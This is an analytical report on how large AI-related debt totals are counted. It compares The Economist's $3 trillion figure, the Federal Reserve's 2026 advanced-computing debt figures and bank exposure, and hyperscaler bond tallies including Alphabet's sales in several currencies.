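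Subtracting the 2023 figure from the 2026 figure is a simple way to remove ordinary borrowing without judging what each bond was for. It leaves about $640 billion, slightly above the estimate that counts only a share of utility bonds. The method assumes that without AI these companies would have borrowed the same amount in 2026 as in 2023. They would probably have borrowed somewhat more, if only because prices rose and more of their old debt came due, so $640 billion is more likely too high than too low.

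### Rebuilding the $3 trillion

The share of the $3 trillion that dates from earlier years varies widely by company. Oracle borrowed only $25 billion of its $169 billion debt in 2026. At the other extreme, the ten listed neoclouds have borrowed $57 billion of their $100 billion debt since January.

The Economist does not break down most of the $3 trillion, but other figures account for a large part of it. Xinhua reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, expects the balance-sheet debt of seven large AI companies to exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026. The seven probably include the core four and Oracle.

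Utilities' debt can be estimated from their funds from operations, roughly the cash their business earns before investment. DeVries and colleagues put these funds at 14.5% of the sector's debt in the third quarter of 2025, and found that utilities were paying for 55% of their capital spending from their own cash. Annual spending was around $200 billion, so about $110 billion came from internal cash, and funds from operations must have been at least that much. Dividing $110 billion by 0.145 gives about $760 billion of debt. The true figure is probably higher, because utilities also pay dividends out of the same cash. New borrowing after that quarter would have added roughly $80 billion by October 2026, for a total near $840 billion.

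A separate check gives a larger figure for utilities' debt. In late 2025 JPMorgan calculated that AI-related companies made up 14.5% of a US index of investment-grade bonds, including 5.3% from utilities involved in data centers. Utilities thus owed about 37% of the AI-related bonds in the index, and the same share of $3 trillion would be $1.1 trillion. That is probably too high for October 2026, since technology companies had borrowed much faster than utilities since then, but it supports the idea that utilities are one of the largest parts of the total.

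| Borrowers | Debt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US utilities | about $840 billion | estimate from cash flow |
| Seven large AI companies | about $800 billion | Barr's forecast for the end of 2026 |
| Data center SPVs | at least $105 billion | borrowing in 2026 plus the Beignet deal |
| Ten listed neoclouds | $100 billion | The Economist |
| Chipmakers and their suppliers | at least $84 billion | borrowing in 2026 only |
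| SoftBank | at least $25 billion | borrowing in 2026 only |
| Total | about $1.95 trillion | |

This leaves more than $1 trillion unexplained. Part of it must be debt that SoftBank and the chipmakers owed before 2026, which the table leaves out. The rest would be the debt of equipment suppliers and of power companies outside the CreditSights figures. If Barr's seven companies do not include Oracle and SpaceX, those two would add at least $234 billion. Some debt could also be counted twice, for instance if Nvidia is one of the seven, which would lower the total. The $3 trillion is believable for a long enough list of companies, but hard to reach without large industrial and energy companies whose main business is not AI. For comparison, the Federal Reserve puts outstanding AI debt at $1.1 trillion.

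Roughly $1.1 trillion or more of the $3 trillion in debt dates from before 2023, when the AI boom was just beginning. This estimate uses The Economist's two borrowing figures, a little over $210 billion for 2023 and $850 billion for 2026. If borrowing grew at a steady rate in between, the companies borrowed about $330 billion in 2024 and $530 billion in 2025, for a total of about $1.9 trillion since the start of 2023. That leaves about $1.1 trillion of older debt, or more if the companies have repaid any of their recent borrowing.

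The companies probably owed more than that going into 2023. About a fifth of utilities' bond sales replaced maturing debt in the CreditSights forecast, and the share was closer to a third in Neuberger Berman's figures for 2025. If a quarter of all the borrowing since 2023 replaced older debt, the companies' debt grew by about $1.4 trillion from roughly $1.6 trillion. Borrowing also probably grew more slowly in 2024 and 2025 than the steady growth assumed here, since hyperscalers did most of their 2025 borrowing in the last few months of the year. If so, an even larger share of the $3 trillion would predate the boom. That share is probably at least about a third, and could quite possibly be half.

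Lenders still have to consider the older debt. But a headline saying that AI companies "have piled up" $3 trillion implies that they borrowed it for AI, when much of it is older debt.

### Whether power companies belong in the total

Power companies have tied their new investment to AI. Argus Media reported that Dominion Energy raised its five-year spending plan to $65 billion, citing demand from Virginia's cluster of data centers, and that Oncor, a Texas grid company, raised its plan to $47.5 billion after many requests from data centers. Duke Energy's plan reached $103 billion. Visible Alpha (2026), a data company, gave analysts' forecasts of 2026 capital spending for five large utilities, NextEra, Duke, Southern, American Electric Power and Entergy. These total about $86 billion, nearly 30% more than the year before.

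US electricity demand was nearly flat for almost 20 years, so utilities had little reason to expand, but S&P Global cites a forecast from the consulting firm Grid Strategies that data centers will push growth to 5.7% a year from 2026 through 2030. Hubbell, which makes electrical equipment, said that data centers' purchases had risen 80% since 2025 (Penrod, 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*). A total that counts only technology companies' debt leaves out borrowing by other companies that would not have happened without the technology companies.

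The wide count also reflects the fact that an ordinary utility bond finances the whole company. Buyers cannot choose to finance only the service to hospitals and households. If the utility builds a gas plant for data centers that never open, the loss weakens the company and so affects all its bondholders. CreditSights considers overbuilding a real danger. It calculated that utilities plan to connect 112 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, nearly three times the 40 gigawatts that will be needed according to outside estimates.

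One portfolio manager told Hoffman that this risk was small, because other customers would take the power if technology companies did not. That may be true of a single plant in a growing region, but it is less convincing for the whole country. If 72 gigawatts of planned data centers were not built, the 40 gigawatts of other new demand that Neuberger Berman expects could absorb only about half of the surplus, and utilities have presumably planned for that demand already. But a plan to connect a data center does not mean that a power plant has been built for it, and utilities could cancel many projects before spending much on them.

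The argument against counting all this debt is that an AI slump would threaten utilities' lenders less than CoreWeave's. Households, shops and factories provide most of a typical utility's revenue, and regulators normally let it recover approved costs from them. A slump would hurt CoreWeave's ability to pay its lenders almost at once, but it would affect a utility's lenders only after the utility had failed to pass on the cost. Customers may be worse off than lenders. Xinhua cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which found that average retail electricity prices rose 2.7% in places where data centers arrived.

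Utilities have also started to protect themselves through special tariffs. Regulators have approved more than a dozen, which require data centers to provide collateral, pay for a minimum amount of power and pay a fee if they leave early. CreditSights expected the sector's credit quality to remain stable in 2026 despite the rise in spending. The sector's ratio of funds from operations to debt had improved from 13.8% to 14.5% during 2025. Rising interest rates have since made financing harder. DiGangi (2026), in *Rising interest rates challenge utility financing plans, US Bank managing director says*, quotes Tim Keller, a banker who lends to utilities, on how quickly rates had risen. But Keller also said the sector had always needed a great deal of capital and data centers were adding to this need.

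JPMorgan, which included utilities in its own wide count, conceded that the 14.5% almost certainly overstated the credit risk from AI, because utilities do not get all their revenue from data centers. The same objection applies to The Economist's totals. They are reasonable measures of how much companies connected with AI borrow and owe, but they overstate how much was borrowed for AI and how much lenders could lose if AI disappoints.

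A compromise would be to count each utility's debt in proportion to its business with data centers. The US Department of Energy expected data centers to use between 6.7% and 12% of the country's electricity by 2028. Even at 12%, only about $100 billion of the estimated $840 billion of utility debt would count, and the $3 trillion total would fall to about $2.3 trillion. Applying 12% to every utility would count too little of the debt of Dominion, which serves a cluster of data centers in Virginia, and too much of the debt of a utility that serves none.

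## The Federal Reserve's $680 billion

The Federal Reserve reported on November 13, 2026, in its second Financial Stability Report of the year, that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for "advanced computing" by October. The Economist seems to have added up everything that a list of companies borrowed, whereas the Fed seems to have picked out particular debt deals. The Fed's rule for which deals to count leaves out the most private part of the market.

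The figures come from a section called "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout". Lichtenberg notes that none of the five previous editions had such a section. The closest was the November 2025 edition's discussion of AI and algorithmic trading.

| The Fed's measure | Amount | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing | more than $680 billion | 2026, to October |
| The same | $130 billion | all of 2023 |
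| Share of investment-grade issuance by nonfinancial companies | about 31% | 2026 (under 6% in 2023) |
| Public debt outstanding for advanced computing | more than $1.1 trillion | October 2026 |
| Balance-sheet debt of seven technology companies | above $800 billion | forecast for the end of 2026 |
| Exposure of the largest US banks | close to $1 trillion | November 2026 report |

### A figure for 2026 alone

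The $680 billion probably covers borrowing in 2026 alone. EconoTimes reads it that way, and the Fed's comparison with "all of 2023" makes most sense if the larger figure covers part of a single year. "By October" could in principle also mean everything issued since the boom began.

Other counts also show that the $680 billion cannot be a running total since the start of 2023. Morgan Stanley found that six companies alone issued about $254 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A running total would leave only $204 billion for 2026 after subtracting the Fed's $130 billion for 2023, Morgan Stanley's $216 billion for 2025, and another $130 billion for 2024, assuming borrowing did not grow from 2023 to 2024.

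The Fed's total is therefore about five times the 2023 figure, though the Fed used only information available up to October 28. The monthly pace rose from about $11 billion in 2023 to at least $68 billion in 2026, more than six times as much. If the count stops at the end of September, the 2026 pace was about $76 billion a month, or about seven times the 2023 pace. The technology giants sold tens of billions of dollars of bonds in the last week of October, and the Fed probably counted only some of them.

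No account of the report mentions repayments, so the $680 billion is presumably issuance rather than net borrowing.

### Public deals, Rule 144A and what they miss

According to EconoTimes, the Fed counted public deals and private securities sold under Rule 144A, but excluded private placements under Section 4(a)(2).

A company that offers bonds to the public in the United States normally has to register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, and publish a prospectus. Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act exempts sales that don't involve a public offering. A developer might use this exemption to sell $500 million of notes directly to three insurers.

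Under Rule 144A, the company sells its bonds privately to an investment bank, which immediately resells them to large institutions, generally those that own at least $100 million of securities. The bonds are legally private but resemble public ones in practice, because dozens of investors may see the offering document, rating agencies usually rate the bonds, and dealers trade them afterwards. Data companies can record the date and size of each sale, whereas a placement with three insurers may leave no record that an outsider can find.

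The Fed's count therefore depends more on whether a deal is visible than on whether it is public or private. This makes the count more reliable, since most of the deals in it can be checked, but it leaves out hidden deals by design.

The rule as EconoTimes describes it deals mainly with securities, and much AI borrowing takes the form of loans. A bank's construction loan to a data center is not normally a security, and neither is a typical loan from a private credit fund. "Public deals" may include large loans that banks sell on to many investors, but the term seems very unlikely to include a loan that one bank keeps. 樊, in a summary for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, describes a market that now includes private debt, structured credit and project finance alongside ordinary corporate bonds, though the Fed could not necessarily count all of it.

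Figures for 2025 give a rough idea of how much the Fed's total could be missing. Bloomberg Law counted about $170 billion of data center loans by project lenders that year, and Aldasoro and colleagues found just over $40 billion of new private credit loans to AI companies. The two figures may overlap, and not all of the loans were for AI. But even half of the combined $210 billion would be a large omission, and AI borrowing was much higher in 2026. If the Fed counted no loans of these kinds, a complete total for 2026 could easily exceed $680 billion by $100 billion to $200 billion.

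The Fed acknowledges that sizable private credit deals make it harder to measure how much companies owe for advanced computing. It has only recently begun to fill the same gap in its general statistics. In October 2026 it published *Introducing Private Credit into the Financial Accounts of the United States* (Stefanescu, 2026), a note on adding such lending to its quarterly record of what each part of the economy owns and owes.

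The Fed's total may also include only the foreign bonds that the hyperscalers registered in the United States. A company can sell bonds in Tokyo or Zurich without using Rule 144A or Section 4(a)(2), which are parts of US law. The hyperscalers raised about $72 billion in currencies other than the dollar in the first nine months of 2026.

### What counts as "advanced computing"

None of the accounts explains how the Fed decides which deals are for advanced computing. The term is looser than "AI" and could cover data centers that run ordinary cloud services. 樊 lists advanced computing companies separately from developers of large language models when describing who buys AI chips. The Fed therefore probably uses the term for neoclouds and other companies that supply computing power, whatever their customers do with it.

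Hyperscaler bonds that finance no particular project are again the hardest to count. The Fed has to include them in full, leave them out, or estimate how much of the money went into computing. This choice affects most of the total because, according to 樊, investment-grade technology companies issued most of the $680 billion, or more than $340 billion.

The Fed probably counts these bonds in full. The technology companies could not have accounted for most of the total if the Fed had left these bonds out, and it could hardly have split each bond's proceeds by purpose. So some of the $680 billion probably paid for share buybacks or replaced old debt.

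There is no sign that the Fed counts power companies' bonds in the same way. It does include utilities in its estimate of bank exposure, so it considers them part of the financing chain. But if it had added all of the roughly $120 billion of bonds that US utilities probably sold by mid-October, such a large group would likely appear in at least one of the accounts.

### Nearly a third of investment-grade borrowing

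Advanced computing accounted for about 31% of the investment-grade debt that nonfinancial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. Nonfinancial companies are all companies except banks, insurers and other financial firms.

The 31% also allows a check on the $680 billion. If investment-grade companies issued more than $340 billion of that total, and this was 31% of the investment-grade market, the whole market must have been at least $1.1 trillion. EconoTimes estimates investment-grade AI bonds at about $368 billion, without naming its source. That would imply a market of about $1.2 trillion and put investment-grade companies' share of the $680 billion at 54%, which fits the claim that they issued most of it. Weaker companies, project SPVs and asset-backed securities would account for the other $310 billion or so.

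The mix of borrowers has probably changed since 2023. Even if the investment-grade market had been as large then, 6% of $1.2 trillion is only about $70 billion, slightly more than half of that year's $130 billion. The market was almost certainly smaller, since BNY found that investment-grade issuance reached a record in the first half of 2026, so investment-grade companies may well have issued less than half of the 2023 total. John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said in August that he was "not as worried" about the borrowing because companies with high earnings were managing it, according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026).

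The Bank of England's estimate of AI's share is much lower. It expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The two shares differ mostly because they are measured against different markets. If $305 billion is 8%, the whole market is worth about $3.8 trillion, roughly three times the $1.2 trillion implied by the Fed's share. The Bank of England probably includes bonds issued by banks and bonds sold outside the United States. Its 8% is more useful for judging how much AI debt a global bond fund has to absorb, and the Fed's 31% for judging how much of ordinary companies' borrowing is for AI.

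### The seven companies and the $800 billion threshold

The Fed also tracks the balance-sheet debt of Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Broadcom and Nvidia design chips, and the other five run large cloud businesses or data centers. The group's debt includes Oracle's $169 billion but excludes SpaceX's. The group also overlaps with the chipmakers in The Economist's count.

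Press accounts disagree about when these companies' debt passed $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts it above that level by the second quarter of 2026. But Lichtenberg quotes Michael Barr, a Fed governor, as saying in a speech in Milan on November 16 that the debt "is expected to exceed $800 billion before year's end". EconoTimes' earlier article on the speech, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), also gives the $800 billion figure as a forecast.

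Barr's version is almost certainly right. He was citing the Fed's report three days after it came out, and he would have had no reason to forecast in November that the debt would pass a level it had already passed by June. The error probably comes from a chart in the report that shows the seven companies' debt and other obligations through the second quarter, since a writer could easily have attached the chart's last date to the year-end forecast. The seven companies therefore owed less than $800 billion in the middle of 2026, and the Fed expected them to owe more than that by December 31.

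The $800 billion excludes the more than $3 trillion of future leases, guarantees and other commitments that the Fed reports for the same seven companies. Because it measures debt outstanding, it includes older debt unrelated to AI, such as what Broadcom borrowed to buy other companies.

### What the $1.1 trillion leaves out

The Fed estimates that borrowers owed more than $1.1 trillion of public debt for advanced computing in October 2026. Very little of this seems to date from before the AI boom. Borrowers issued $680 billion in 2026, and adding the Fed's figure for 2023 and Morgan Stanley's for 2025 brings the sum to $1.03 trillion. That leaves only about $75 billion for 2024 and the years before 2023, unless borrowers have repaid a lot of the newer debt. By contrast, probably at least a third of The Economist's $3 trillion dates from before 2023.

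The seven companies' debt offers a second, weaker test. If they owed $750 billion to $800 billion in October and the Fed included all of it, only $300 billion to $350 billion of the $1.1 trillion would remain for everyone else. But other borrowers probably issued about that much debt in 2026 alone. The Economist reports that the core four and Oracle borrowed $239 billion by mid-October, and Nvidia and Broadcom borrowed at most the $84 billion it reports for all chipmakers and their suppliers. Subtracting that combined maximum of $323 billion from the Fed's $680 billion leaves at least $357 billion for other borrowers, who also had debt from earlier years. The late-October bond sales would narrow the gap, and the two counts may treat some deals differently.

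Both tests suggest that the Fed left out at least some of the technology companies' older bonds. It may have started its count in a particular year, or judged older deals by their purpose. Either way, the $1.1 trillion is closer to what companies have borrowed for the boom than The Economist's $3 trillion is. The $1.1 trillion must also overlap heavily with the seven companies' debt, so adding the two would count many bonds twice.

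### Why the Fed counts AI debt

The Fed publishes its Financial Stability Report to assess whether the financial system could withstand shocks, according to Newsroom America's *Federal Reserve Board Publishes Financial Stability Report* (2026). The Federal Reserve's May *Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists four kinds of weakness the Fed looks for: high asset prices, borrowing by businesses and households, borrowing by financial firms, and funding that could suddenly dry up. AI debt falls mainly under the second, although it can affect all four.

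Morgan Stanley's clients need to know how many bonds are coming to market, and at what price. Readers of The Economist want to know roughly how much the industry has borrowed and whether it can repay. The Fed is more interested in who would lose money if AI disappointed, and whether those losses would force other lenders to lend less. A small total held mostly by a few heavily indebted funds could be more dangerous than a much larger one held by lenders that can absorb the losses.

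The Fed considers the $680 billion alongside figures for the whole economy. According to 樊, the Fed found that corporate debt was still falling gradually relative to the US economy, although the ratio remained in the top quarter of its historical range. AI companies were therefore taking a much larger share of corporate borrowing without causing a general surge in debt. That makes lenders more dependent on one industry, which a total for AI debt alone would not show.

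Barr also compared the AI boom with the telecommunications boom that began in 1995, when companies borrowed heavily to build broadband networks. He found that the large cloud companies' cumulative capital spending and debt issuance since 2020 had not yet overtaken the telecom companies' totals, but the Fed thought the pace of investment might soon change that.

Market participants had become more worried too. The New York Fed surveyed 23 contacts at banks, funds and advisory firms in September and October, and 20 of them (87%) named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 10 of 20 (50%) in the spring. The increase is striking, but the samples are very small. Some of the contacts were thinking of falling share prices or AI-driven cyberattacks rather than debt.

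The Fed earns no fees from selling bonds, so it has less reason than Morgan Stanley to play down a slump. But its criteria for what to count suit its purpose poorly. Lichtenberg reports that the riskier parts of data center debt are held by high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend mostly to smaller businesses) and other private debt vehicles. Life insurers often buy through the private placements that the Fed leaves out, and private debt funds mostly make loans directly. The count is therefore more complete for companies such as Microsoft, which are very unlikely to default, than for the weaker borrowers most likely to cause losses. Barr warned in his speech that such opacity can worsen a selloff because investors do not know where the risk lies.

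### Nearly $1 trillion at the largest banks

The Fed can see some of this hidden lending from the other side, because it supervises the lenders. It estimates that the largest US bank holding companies, the parent companies of the biggest banks, have close to $1 trillion of exposure to five groups:

- large technology companies
- data center developers
- SPVs set up for advanced computing
- private credit vehicles
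- utilities involved in financing advanced computing

Exposure is broader than debt. It usually means the most a bank could lose if a borrower failed, and it often includes credit lines the borrower has not yet used. It is unclear from the accounts whether the Fed included unused credit lines. The accounts also lack a breakdown by group, so they do not show whether Microsoft or developers with junk ratings owe most of the $1 trillion.

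EconoTimes's headline calls the whole amount "AI exposure", which is probably an overstatement. A technology company may have a credit line for its everyday needs, and a private credit fund may lend to hospitals and restaurants as well as data centers. Unless the Fed separated these uses, the $1 trillion is an upper limit on the banks' AI exposure through these five groups.

The $680 billion also cannot be added to the $1.1 trillion of public debt, because if a bank buys a bond from Oracle, the same debt could appear in both of the Fed's totals. Private credit can cause double counting too. If a private credit fund borrows $60 million from a bank and lends $100 million to a data center developer, the bank's exposure includes the $60 million, while the public debt figure includes neither loan. Adding the two loans would give $160 million, although the developer received only $100 million.

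The Fed still described the banking system as sound and resilient. By regulators' measures, banks' capital, the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses, was close to a record high relative to their assets. The Fed's annual stress tests, which check whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession, cover these exposures.

Barr was less concerned about direct losses on AI debt, partly because of this capital and partly because he thought the debt behind the boom was still limited. He worried more about hedge funds, which often trade with borrowed money. Their borrowing was the highest since the Fed's data began in 2013, and a sharp fall in AI share prices could force them to sell other assets quickly, pushing down the prices of those assets too. Banks that lend to hedge funds could then lose money from the fall in AI shares even if they had lent to none of the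 five groups.

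## Counts limited to the largest technology companies

The Federal Reserve had trouble seeing private loans to smaller AI borrowers. Many headline figures avoid this problem because they include only bonds issued by a handful of large technology companies. These bonds are mostly public and their sizes are known, so the totals are the most reliable available. Although reliable, they are the least complete totals because they leave out bank loans, SPVs and smaller companies.

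### The main counts

S&P Global, the financial data and ratings company, counted $225 billion of bonds by the middle of 2026 from hyperscalers and "related entities" such as Nvidia. It expected $400 billion for the full year, according to *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever* (Ma, 2026). In mid-July, *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) cited a Bloomberg figure of more than $300 billion, which covers only Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Oracle but goes back to the start of 2025.

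*Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’ are on a $1 trillion borrowing* (Gerut, 2026) gives $121 billion for those four companies and Microsoft in 2025 alone, three times what the five sold in 2020. The investment bank Goldman Sachs counts $108 billion for the same five companies in 2025, according to 中财网's *高盛预测2027年科技巨头AI投资35%靠债务* (2026). Goldman had counted another $296 billion for 2026 by about November 5, according to 凤凰网's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026), which cites a note by the bank's credit strategist Amanda Lynam.

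InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026) cites two more totals that Bloomberg published on October 29: $387 billion for leading US technology companies since 2025, and more than $313 billion for hyperscalers and data center developers in 2026.

| Who counted | Companies | Currencies | Period | Bonds sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerut | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | not stated | 2025 | $121 billion |
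| Goldman Sachs | the same five | apparently all | 2025 | $108 billion |
| S&P Global | hyperscalers and related companies such as Nvidia | not stated | 2026, to midyear | $225 billion |
| Bloomberg | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | not stated | January 2025 to mid-July 2026 | more than $300 billion |
| Bloomberg | leading US technology companies | not stated | January 2025 to late October 2026 | $387 billion |
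| Bloomberg | hyperscalers and data center developers | not stated | 2026, to late October | more than $313 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | apparently all | 2026, to about November 5 | $296 billion |

### How well they agree

Most of these counts agree closely once they cover the same companies. Microsoft had not sold investment-grade bonds in the United States since 2017, so until the end of October a count of "five hyperscalers" in practice covered four. Goldman's total for 2026 had reached $194 billion in July. Adding its $108 billion for 2025 gives $302 billion, which fits Bloomberg's "more than $300 billion" for the four companies that were borrowing.

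Morgan Stanley's count is also consistent with Goldman's. Its $254 billion through September covers Goldman's five companies and SpaceX, which sold $25 billion of bonds in June. Subtracting those bonds leaves $229 billion, which is also what Goldman's five companies had sold by October 28. The other $67 billion of Goldman's $296 billion came later. Bloomberg's $387 billion equals Goldman's total for 2025, plus its 2026 total through October 28, plus $25 billion each for SpaceX and Nvidia, which also sold bonds in June. Bloomberg may count slightly different companies, so the exact match is probably luck, but the totals are close.

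The figures for 2025 agree less closely. The Bloomberg Law guide gives $93 billion for bonds in the US market, compared with Goldman's $108 billion, and the $15 billion difference is probably euro bonds. The Economist's $83 billion for the core four, plus the $25.8 billion of notes that Gerut reports for Oracle, comes to about $109 billion, which supports Goldman's figure. Gerut does not explain what the $121 billion includes, and the extra $13 billion over Goldman's total is hard to account for. For comparisons with 2026, $108 billion is the safer figure.

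Reports also give different periods for Goldman's $194 billion. 中财网 assigns it to the first half of 2026, while The Next Web's *Alphabet raises A$5.5bn in Australia* (2026) gives the same amount for hyperscalers in the first seven months. The seven-month period fits the later deals better. Goldman's total rose by only $35 billion between July's count and October 28, and Alphabet's two August sales and Amazon's sterling bond in September account for almost all of that increase. Amazon's $25 billion sale in July must therefore already have been in the $194 billion.

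This makes the first-half total for the five companies about $169 billion. S&P Global's $225 billion is much higher, but most of the gap would disappear if its "related entities" include both Nvidia and SpaceX, whose June bonds came to $50 billion.

The reported growth rates are less consistent than the totals. S&P Global's total was up 973.7% from a year earlier, which implies about $21 billion in the first half of 2025. The Next Web says that hyperscalers' $194 billion was about 80% more than in "the same period last year". That would put the earlier figure at $108 billion, which is Goldman's total for all of 2025. The article seems to have compared seven months of 2026 with all twelve months of 2025, which would understate the growth.

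### Alphabet's bonds, deal by deal

Alphabet is useful to check because it borrowed in many currencies and its law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, published the terms of most of the sales. The firm's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) covers the first, a seven-part sale of $20 billion in dollar bonds. The next day Alphabet sold bonds in sterling and Swiss francs, including a rare 100-year sterling bond. Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* puts the total for the three sales at just under $32 billion.

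Reuters' *Alphabet raises $3.9 billion in inaugural Australian dollar bond* (2026) and *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026) give dollar values for later deals in Australia and Canada. A filing by Alphabet (2026) covers the yen bonds, and dpa-AFX's *Alphabet Launches EUR6 Bln Bond Sale Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026) covers November's euro bonds. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026) gives the yields and maturities of the Hong Kong and Singapore dollar bonds but not their sizes.

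| Date in 2026 | Bonds sold | In US dollars | Source for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 9 | $20 billion | $20.0 billion | Cleary Gottlieb |
| February 10 | £5.5 billion and CHF 3.055 billion | just under $12 billion | Cleary Gottlieb, Bloomberg |
| May | €9 billion | about $10.1 billion | Cleary Gottlieb |
| May | C$8.5 billion | about $5.9 billion | Cleary Gottlieb |
| May | ¥576.9 billion | about $3.8 billion | Alphabet |
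| August 6 | $25 billion | $25.0 billion | Cleary Gottlieb |
| August 19 | A$5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | Reuters |
| **January to September** | | **about $80.5 billion** | |
| November 2 | €6 billion | $6.7 billion | dpa-AFX |
| November 12 | Hong Kong and Singapore dollars | unknown | EconoTimes |
| November 19 | C$6 billion | $4.2 billion | Reuters |

The conversions for May are approximate. The euro and Canadian dollar amounts use the exchange rates implied by the November deals, and the yen amount uses a rate of about 150 to the dollar, typical of recent years. The sum for the first nine months is still very close to Alphabet's own figure. The company's quarterly filing lists $80.8 billion of notes, with $45 billion in dollars and $35.8 billion in other currencies, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026).

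An outsider with a list of Alphabet's bond sales can get within about half a percent of the figure in the company's accounts, which is why banks with different methods produce nearly the same totals for the hyperscalers. No one could estimate a private loan to a data center developer this way.

Alphabet accounts for about half of the hyperscalers' borrowing in currencies other than the dollar, with $35.8 billion of the roughly $72 billion that Morgan Stanley found.

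### What different rules do to Alphabet's total

| Rule | Alphabet's total |
|---|---|
| Dollar bonds, January to June 2026 | $20 billion |
| Dollar bonds, January to September 2026 | $45 billion |
| Bonds in all currencies, January to June 2026 | about $52 billion |
| Bonds in all currencies, January to September 2026 | $80.8 billion |
| Bonds in all currencies, January to November 20, 2026 | at least $91.7 billion |
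| Debt outstanding, middle of 2026 | about $102 billion |
| Bonds in all currencies, January 2025 to August 19, 2026 | more than $114 billion |
| Debt outstanding, November 20, 2026 | roughly $140 billion |

Which currencies a count includes matters more for Alphabet than for most companies. *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out* (Dina, 2026) reported that Alphabet said after its August sale it would borrow in the US market twice a year. It had already sold dollar bonds in February and August, so a count of dollar bonds shows no new borrowing for the rest of the autumn. In November alone, Alphabet borrowed in four other currencies.

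A smaller problem is that a tally of bonds registered with the US market regulator would miss at least $3.9 billion of the $80.8 billion. Alphabet did not register its Australian bonds, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Inaugural A$5.5 Billion AUD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026).

The Next Web gave both the $102 billion and $114 billion figures for Alphabet's debt in one sentence on August 19, but they appear to be for different dates. Alphabet had $46.5 billion of long-term debt at the end of 2025 and sold $52 billion of bonds in the first half of 2026. Together these come to about $98 billion, so the $102 billion is probably its total debt in June. The $114 billion seems to include the bonds it sold in August. Adding all bond sales since June to the $102 billion gives the estimate of roughly $140 billion for November, which doesn't subtract any repayments or include the Hong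 Kong and Singapore bonds.

Alphabet's issuance is a fair approximation of its net borrowing because the company had only about $12 billion of debt at the end of 2024 and so has little to refinance. The same is broadly true of its peers. Jeffrey Papai, a Goldman credit trader, estimated in September that hyperscalers and chipmakers together have only about $45 billion of debt maturing in 2027 and 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *高盛警告：AI债务市场进入“风暴眼”，短暂喘息之后将迎来更大冲击* (2026). Across the US investment-grade market, by contrast, Goldman expects $2.4 trillion of issuance in 2027 but only $1.15 trillion of net supply, according to 金融界's *高盛预计2027年全球信用债供应创新高 美国投资级发行2.4万亿美元* (2026). Refinancing can therefore greatly inflate a total that includes utilities, but it hardly affects a total for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta.

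### Borrowing that these counts miss

Large technology companies can lease equipment instead of selling bonds to buy it. *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that SpaceX committed in October to a financing of roughly $40 billion led by the investment firm Apollo. An entity managed by Apollo will sell Rule 144A bonds, buy Nvidia chips with the money and lease them to SpaceX for about five years. Another new entity, funded partly by about $43.5 billion of senior debt, will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to the AI developer Anthropic.

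Neither deal had closed by late October. Together they would be worth more than a third of the $229 billion in bonds that the five companies Goldman counts had sold by then, but no count of those companies' bonds would include them.

By September, the five hyperscalers, Nvidia and the special-purpose vehicles (SPVs) that lease data centers to them had issued about $320 billion of debt in 2026, according to Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan, as reported by 华尔街见闻. The companies' own bonds account for about $250 billion of this, so the SPVs must have borrowed around $70 billion.

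Lynam's note for Goldman also shows the gap, using a wider measure. It lists 14 AI-related sales of more than $10 billion each in the dollar investment-grade market in 2026, worth about $330 billion in total. The five hyperscalers sold at most about $254 billion of that, because Alphabet borrowed at least $42 billion of their $296 billion in other currencies. Other borrowers must therefore have raised at least $76 billion in these deals. Nvidia and SpaceX raised $50 billion of that, and SPVs probably raised most of the rest.

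None of the lists limited to hyperscalers include CoreWeave or other neoclouds. These counts are reliable to within a few billion dollars for the technology giants' bond sales, but they contain almost no information about the weakest borrowers.

None of the debt totals include share sales, but these can affect how much a company borrows. Alphabet raised about $85 billion by selling shares in June, slightly more than it raised from bonds in nine months. Without that money it would presumably have borrowed more.

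### The bond sales from October 29

In September, Papai expected the fourth quarter to be the quietest for AI bonds since the boom began, with only one more large bond sale by a hyperscaler. Goldman's researchers had also thought Microsoft would not need to borrow before the end of the year. Both forecasts proved wrong within days of the companies' third-quarter results.

*Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026) reported that Microsoft began selling its first US investment-grade bonds in more than nine years on October 29. Microsoft set the size of the sale at $25 billion the next day. Its previous sale, in 2017, raised $17 billion. The company offered up to ten bonds, with terms from two to 40 years, according to *微软(MSFT.US)时隔9年重返美国投资级债市 拟筹250亿美元加码AI投资* (金融界, 2026). Microsoft has the highest possible rating from both Moody's and S&P.

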